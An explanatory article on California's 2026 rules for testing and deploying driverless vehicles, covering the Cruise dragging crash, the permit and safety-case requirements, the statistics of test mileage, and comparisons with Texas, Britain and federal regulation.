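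Waymo has returned to an earlier stage of testing on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel. These drivers can seek out roadworks instead of waiting to come across them. To show that the software wrongly enters no more than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake, as in the earlier calculation for test drivers. Fifty cars that each passed three closures a night would reach that number in 20 nights. But if all 50 passed the same three closures on a given night, they would test only three layouts that night. At that rate, testing 3,000 different layouts would take almost three years.

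## California's steps from test driver to driverless car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The taxi had barely begun to brake when it ran her over at about 30 km/h. It stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries. The driver of the first car fled.

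Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after a minor collision so that they would not block traffic. This is usually the right response to a scrape from another vehicle, but a car with a person underneath it must stay where it is. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The software was also no longer tracking the woman, although one of the car's cameras still showed her legs.

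Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees played a video of the crash to officials that day without mentioning the dragging, and that poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. The California DMV said the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. It learned from another agency that the taxi had moved again, and received the full video ten days later.

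On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment because of the danger to the public and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with drivers. It recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service that December.

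The crash exposed a gap in testing with drivers. A test driver takes over after a collision, so those miles provide little evidence about what the software would do next. Driverless miles had not revealed the fault in time either, although Cruise had driven about 5 million of them by its own count, 100 times the number California now requires before deployment.

The Cruise case also showed how much a regulator depends on the company for evidence. After Uber's crash in Tempe, investigators could question the test driver, but nobody was inside the Cruise taxi, and Cruise held the taxi's recordings.

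### Three permits

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must test with a driver, then without one, before offering a commercial driverless service. They need a separate permit for each step.

Before testing on public roads, a company must test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating domain as closely as practicable. It must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages. It may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them.

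A light vehicle needs at least 50,000 miles with a test driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before deployment. A vehicle rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more needs 500,000 miles in each phase. Up to 400,000 of those may be driven in other states. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per phase.

Companies need further approval for seven kinds of change, according to California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

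- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- different days or hours
- the removal of a restriction, for example on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle

Each listed change normally requires another 25,000 miles for light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy ones. A company that wants to extend its service from 10 pm to midnight may therefore have to drive another 25,000 miles. Software updates are not on the list, so a company can replace the neural network controlling its cars without driving the extra miles, unless the new network also involves one of the listed changes. The software may matter more, since the fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses came from an update, in places where the cars were already driving.

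### The safety case

Applicants must also describe their safety case, the structured argument that their cars are safe enough for the intended use. The California DMV requires five kinds of evidence:

- **Functional safety** concerns breakdowns, such as a camera that stops working.
- **Safety of the intended function** concerns a system that works as designed but has an inadequate design. Uber's software, which made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, is an example.
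- **AI safety** concerns risks specific to machine learning. For example, retraining a network to handle roadworks might make it worse at recognising cyclists.
- **Cybersecurity** concerns attacks on the car or the systems that support it.
- **Operational safety** concerns the running of the fleet, including maintenance and the people who assist the cars remotely.

The description must cover 14 subjects, though a company may explain why one does not apply. Several address failures in earlier crashes. For example, a company must describe how its modifications affect the vehicle's original safety features, such as the automatic braking that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. It must also describe its system for managing safety, with examples of incidents it detected and how it responded. For driverless cars, companies must report the average and maximum delay in communication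 between a car and its remote assistants.

The California DMV does not require companies to follow one particular standard. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single standard covers automated driving. The DMV also asks companies to describe how the evidence supports their argument rather than submit all the evidence, which may be highly technical and extensive. This makes the review manageable, but officials will mostly read the company's own account. They can request more information and consult outside experts.

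It is less clear whether the rules would have caught Cruise's fault. One of the 14 subjects is the vehicle's response after a crash, but its three items are communication, support for the people involved and data collection. None explicitly requires the company to show how the car decides whether to move. A good reviewer would ask about this, because stopping safely after a crash sometimes means staying in the lane.

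To approve a deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. Covington, a law firm that advises companies on automated vehicles, notes that the rules do not define the term. This lets officials consider unusual dangers but makes their decisions harder to predict or challenge.

### Reports and restrictions

The rules took effect in stages:

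| Date in 2026 | What began |
|---|---|
| 28 April | Companies could apply for permits to test heavy vehicles |
| 1 July | Police could issue notices for traffic violations by automated cars; companies had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct cars away from an emergency area within two minutes |
| 26 August | Requirements for monthly reports on test vehicles took effect |
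| 30 September | First quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due |

The last two dates assume that the waiting periods ran from 28 April. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. These provisions address a problem San Francisco's fire department raised in 2023, when it recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way.

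Companies testing cars now have to report the miles they drive, system failures that make a test driver take over, and hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer. For driverless tests, companies must also report cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. Hard-braking reports might have drawn attention to the braking that injured Waymo's and Zoox's test drivers. The deployment rules do not require such reports, so this evidence ends when a fleet moves from testing to public service.

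System-failure reports replace California's older disengagement reports, which covered every time automation switched off during a test. The DMV says the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. They also made careful companies look worse, since every early takeover by a driver added to the count.

The replacement may leave out useful cases. A company must report a takeover if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. Suppose the software steers towards a gap between two traffic cones with no sign of a fault, and the driver stops the car. One company might report a malfunction, while another might say that nothing had malfunctioned and the driver was being careful. Regulators need to know about such interventions because they show how often a driver prevented a crash.

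The DMV can now impose limits short of suspending a permit. It can reduce a company's fleet or hours, exclude certain places, roads or weather, or require a driver on board. Its April announcement also mentions limits on speed. Two months before the Cruise crash, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The DMV can now order such a reduction. Its November 2026 restriction on Waymo covered freeways and left the city service running.

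The DMV can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. It can also suspend a deployment permit if any submission contains incorrect or misleading information. That would include an account of a crash that left out the dragging.

### What 50,000 miles can show

If a car crashes at an average rate of r per mile, the chance that it completes n miles without a crash is

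e^(−rn)

This chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a crash, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 3/n. That limit is one crash per 16,700 miles after 50,000 crash-free miles, and one per 167,000 after 500,000.

These limits are weak. In the cities where the IIHS study compared Waymo with human drivers, people have roughly one police-reportable crash every 250,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 37% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, and one as safe as those drivers would have an 18% chance of crashing at least once. A single phase is therefore poor evidence of which car is safer. The rules also require only the miles and an assessment of what happened during them, not a crash-free record.

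The test miles are better at revealing common faults. A fault that appears on average once every 10,000 miles has less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 50,000 miles, so a company whose software still had such faults would probably find them before deployment.

Deaths are much harder to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the US rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse, it would have to drive

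3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Companies testing in California drove a little over 9 million miles in total in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). At that rate, they would take about 30 years to reach 275 million miles, and their results could not simply be combined because each company uses different software. Waymo, with about 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, is one of the few companies that could realistically reach that figure.

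The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The crash rate stays constant, and one crash does not make another more likely.
- The test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later. Sunny suburban streets say little about a wet city centre.
- Nobody prevents crashes during the test. In the first phase a driver does, so a clean record describes the driver and software together.
- The software does not change.

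The last assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose a company releases new software every month and counts only the miles driven by the current version. To drive 275 million miles in 30 days, it would need about 92,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. In practice, engineers count some of the evidence from earlier versions, which is reasonable when an update changes little. But they need a separate argument that the update changed little, because miles driven by earlier versions can't show that.

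### Combining several kinds of evidence

Engineers can test for some rare dangers much faster by dividing them into parts. For a fault like Cruise's, the calculation is

rate of dragging = how often a person ends up under the car × how often the car then moves

Suppose the first happens once every 5 million miles and the car then moves in 1 case out of 100 (both numbers are invented). The car would drag someone once every 500 million miles. Testers would have to drive 1.5 billion miles without a case to show by driving alone that the rate was no higher. But they can estimate how often the first happens from records of ordinary crashes, and about 300 staged collisions with dummies, with the car staying still every time, would show with 95% confidence that it moves no more than 1% of the time.

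The 300 tests must vary, because testers who always place the dummy in front of the left wheel learn nothing about a person under the rear axle. Simulation can cover thousands more positions if someone has checked it against the physical tests. Inspecting the software can show whether the car ever moves off without first checking underneath, and drills can show whether remote staff might order it to move.

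Staged tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Before October 2023, Cruise's engineers could have staged a collision that left a person lying under a stopped car, if they had thought of it. Road driving remains necessary because it produces situations that nobody listed. A safety case needs both kinds of testing and a plan for restricting the fleet when a new danger appears on the road.

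### Texas, Britain and the federal government

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, written by another law firm, California will be the only US state that requires a set number of test miles. Other governments rely on different checks:

| | Before driverless rides for the public | Required test miles | Main powers afterwards |
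|---|---|---|---|
| California | Two phases of testing, then a review of the safety case | 50,000 or 500,000 per phase | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
| Texas | State authorisation based on the company's own certifications | None | Restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation |
| Britain, passenger pilots | Government permit, with local consent for taxi-like services | None | Change, suspend or withdraw the permit |
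| US federal government | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | None | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

Until recently, Texas required no special permit. Under a law it passed in 2025, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially need authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department. They must certify, among other things, that the vehicle can obey traffic law, record data and come to a safe stop if its automation fails. They must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. The state can therefore stop a dangerous operator, but it relies more than California does on the company's word that the vehicle is ready.

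Companies can already test in Britain without a special permit if they use a safety driver, in or outside the vehicle. Under a government code of practice, they should train the driver and prepare a safety case. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds two routes to driverless service. Under its permit scheme for automated passenger services, companies can run pilots similar to taxis or buses. The government planned to open the scheme in spring 2026 and implement the rest of the act in the second half of 2027.

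Under the full system, the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is higher than the standard of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. But the standard is hard to measure, because national statistics do not count careful drivers' crashes separately.

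The British act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they require, with heavier penalties when the omission contributes to a death or serious injury. American authorities relied on reporting rules and general criminal law in the Cruise case, and the company's federal criminal fine was $500,000.

NHTSA learns about automated-vehicle crashes mainly through its standing order on crash reporting. A June 2025 revision gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. California requires the same reports and will keep the June 2025 version in force even if the federal government abolishes it.

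Congress could override part of California's system. Sidley reported in spring 2026 that the proposed SELF-DRIVE Act would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems whose makers have developed a safety case. The public's protection would then depend heavily on who checks the safety case and how thoroughly.

### Objections from industry and unions

Much of the industry welcomed the rules because they opened California to driverless lorries. Kodiak AI, which develops them, told Trucking Dive that it could now seek a permit in the state. While the rules were still in draft, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, supported the goal of a clear and workable route to deployment.

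According to Covington, some companies objected that California's safety case covers more than UL 4600, an established standard for such documents, and worried that outside experts might see trade secrets. The DMV kept the broader requirement and said that contracts would protect confidential material. Covington also notes that the new reports overlap with federal ones, and that requirements such as a light showing when automation is on might conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

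The DMV accepted other objections. It dropped a proposal to make companies running heavy lorries submit every planned route, and it replaced disengagement reports with the narrower measure that companies had requested. Both changes reduced paperwork, but the second also lets the public learn less about test drivers' interventions.

The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, has promised legal action against the rules. It had supported bills requiring a trained person in every heavy automated vehicle, but California's governor vetoed two of them, in 2023 and 2024. The union has an interest in protecting drivers' jobs, but its safety concern is real. A fully loaded American lorry can weigh about 36 tonnes, so at the same speed it has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the 1,800 kg car in the earlier examples. Driving ten times as many test miles gives a tighter limit on how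 often the lorry crashes, but doesn't show how bad a crash would be.

Some critics want proof of safety before deployment, while companies want fewer fixed requirements. The statistics partly support both. Research summarised by Sidley suggests that proof by driving alone could take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles". A 50,000-mile minimum is far too small to prove safety, but it is still a useful check for common faults. Officials or passengers may mistake meeting the minimum for evidence that the car is as safe as a human driver.

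### Lives lost to delay

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, every year of unnecessary delay means that some people die who could have been saved. Kalra and David Groves made this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They modelled many possible futures and compared releasing cars 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Releasing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

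California's minimum test mileage accounts for little of this delay. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would complete 50,000 miles in 25 days, and twenty lorries each driving 500 miles a day would complete 500,000 miles in 50 days. Preparing and reviewing the safety case may well take longer. If California required 275 million miles, the same twenty cars would need more than 370 years.

The argument is strongest when people already know that the cars are safer. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and human drivers would cause about 400 deaths over 1% of that distance. If driverless cars took over those miles, cars that were 10% safer would prevent 40 deaths a year, and cars 10% more dangerous would add 40. To measure the death rate to within about 10%, researchers would need data on some 380 deaths, or roughly a year of driving on that scale, so nobody could confirm the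 10% improvement until the cars were already in wide use.

Releasing driverless cars early can also delay the technology. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would improve with use and that the public would continue to accept them. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and never resumed it. If its cars would have become safer than human drivers, the crash and the company's handling of it also prevented those safety benefits.

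Gradual expansion would reduce both risks. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 50 million miles. At the human rate, it would be involved in about 0.6 deaths a year, and at twice that rate, about 1.2. It would have about 200 police-reportable crashes a year at the human rate, so a doubling would show up quickly. With a million cars, twice the human death rate would mean about 600 extra deaths a year. Minor crashes are an imperfect guide to fatal ones, which often involve higher speeds, so regulators would still need to examine each serious case.

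California's rules control expansion to new roads, speeds and areas more closely than growth in fleet size. A company can choose whether to state its expected fleet size in the safety case, and adding cars of an approved model is not one of the seven changes that require more test miles. Unless the DMV restricts its fleet, a company could grow from 100 cars to 10,000 on the same roads without another round of testing.
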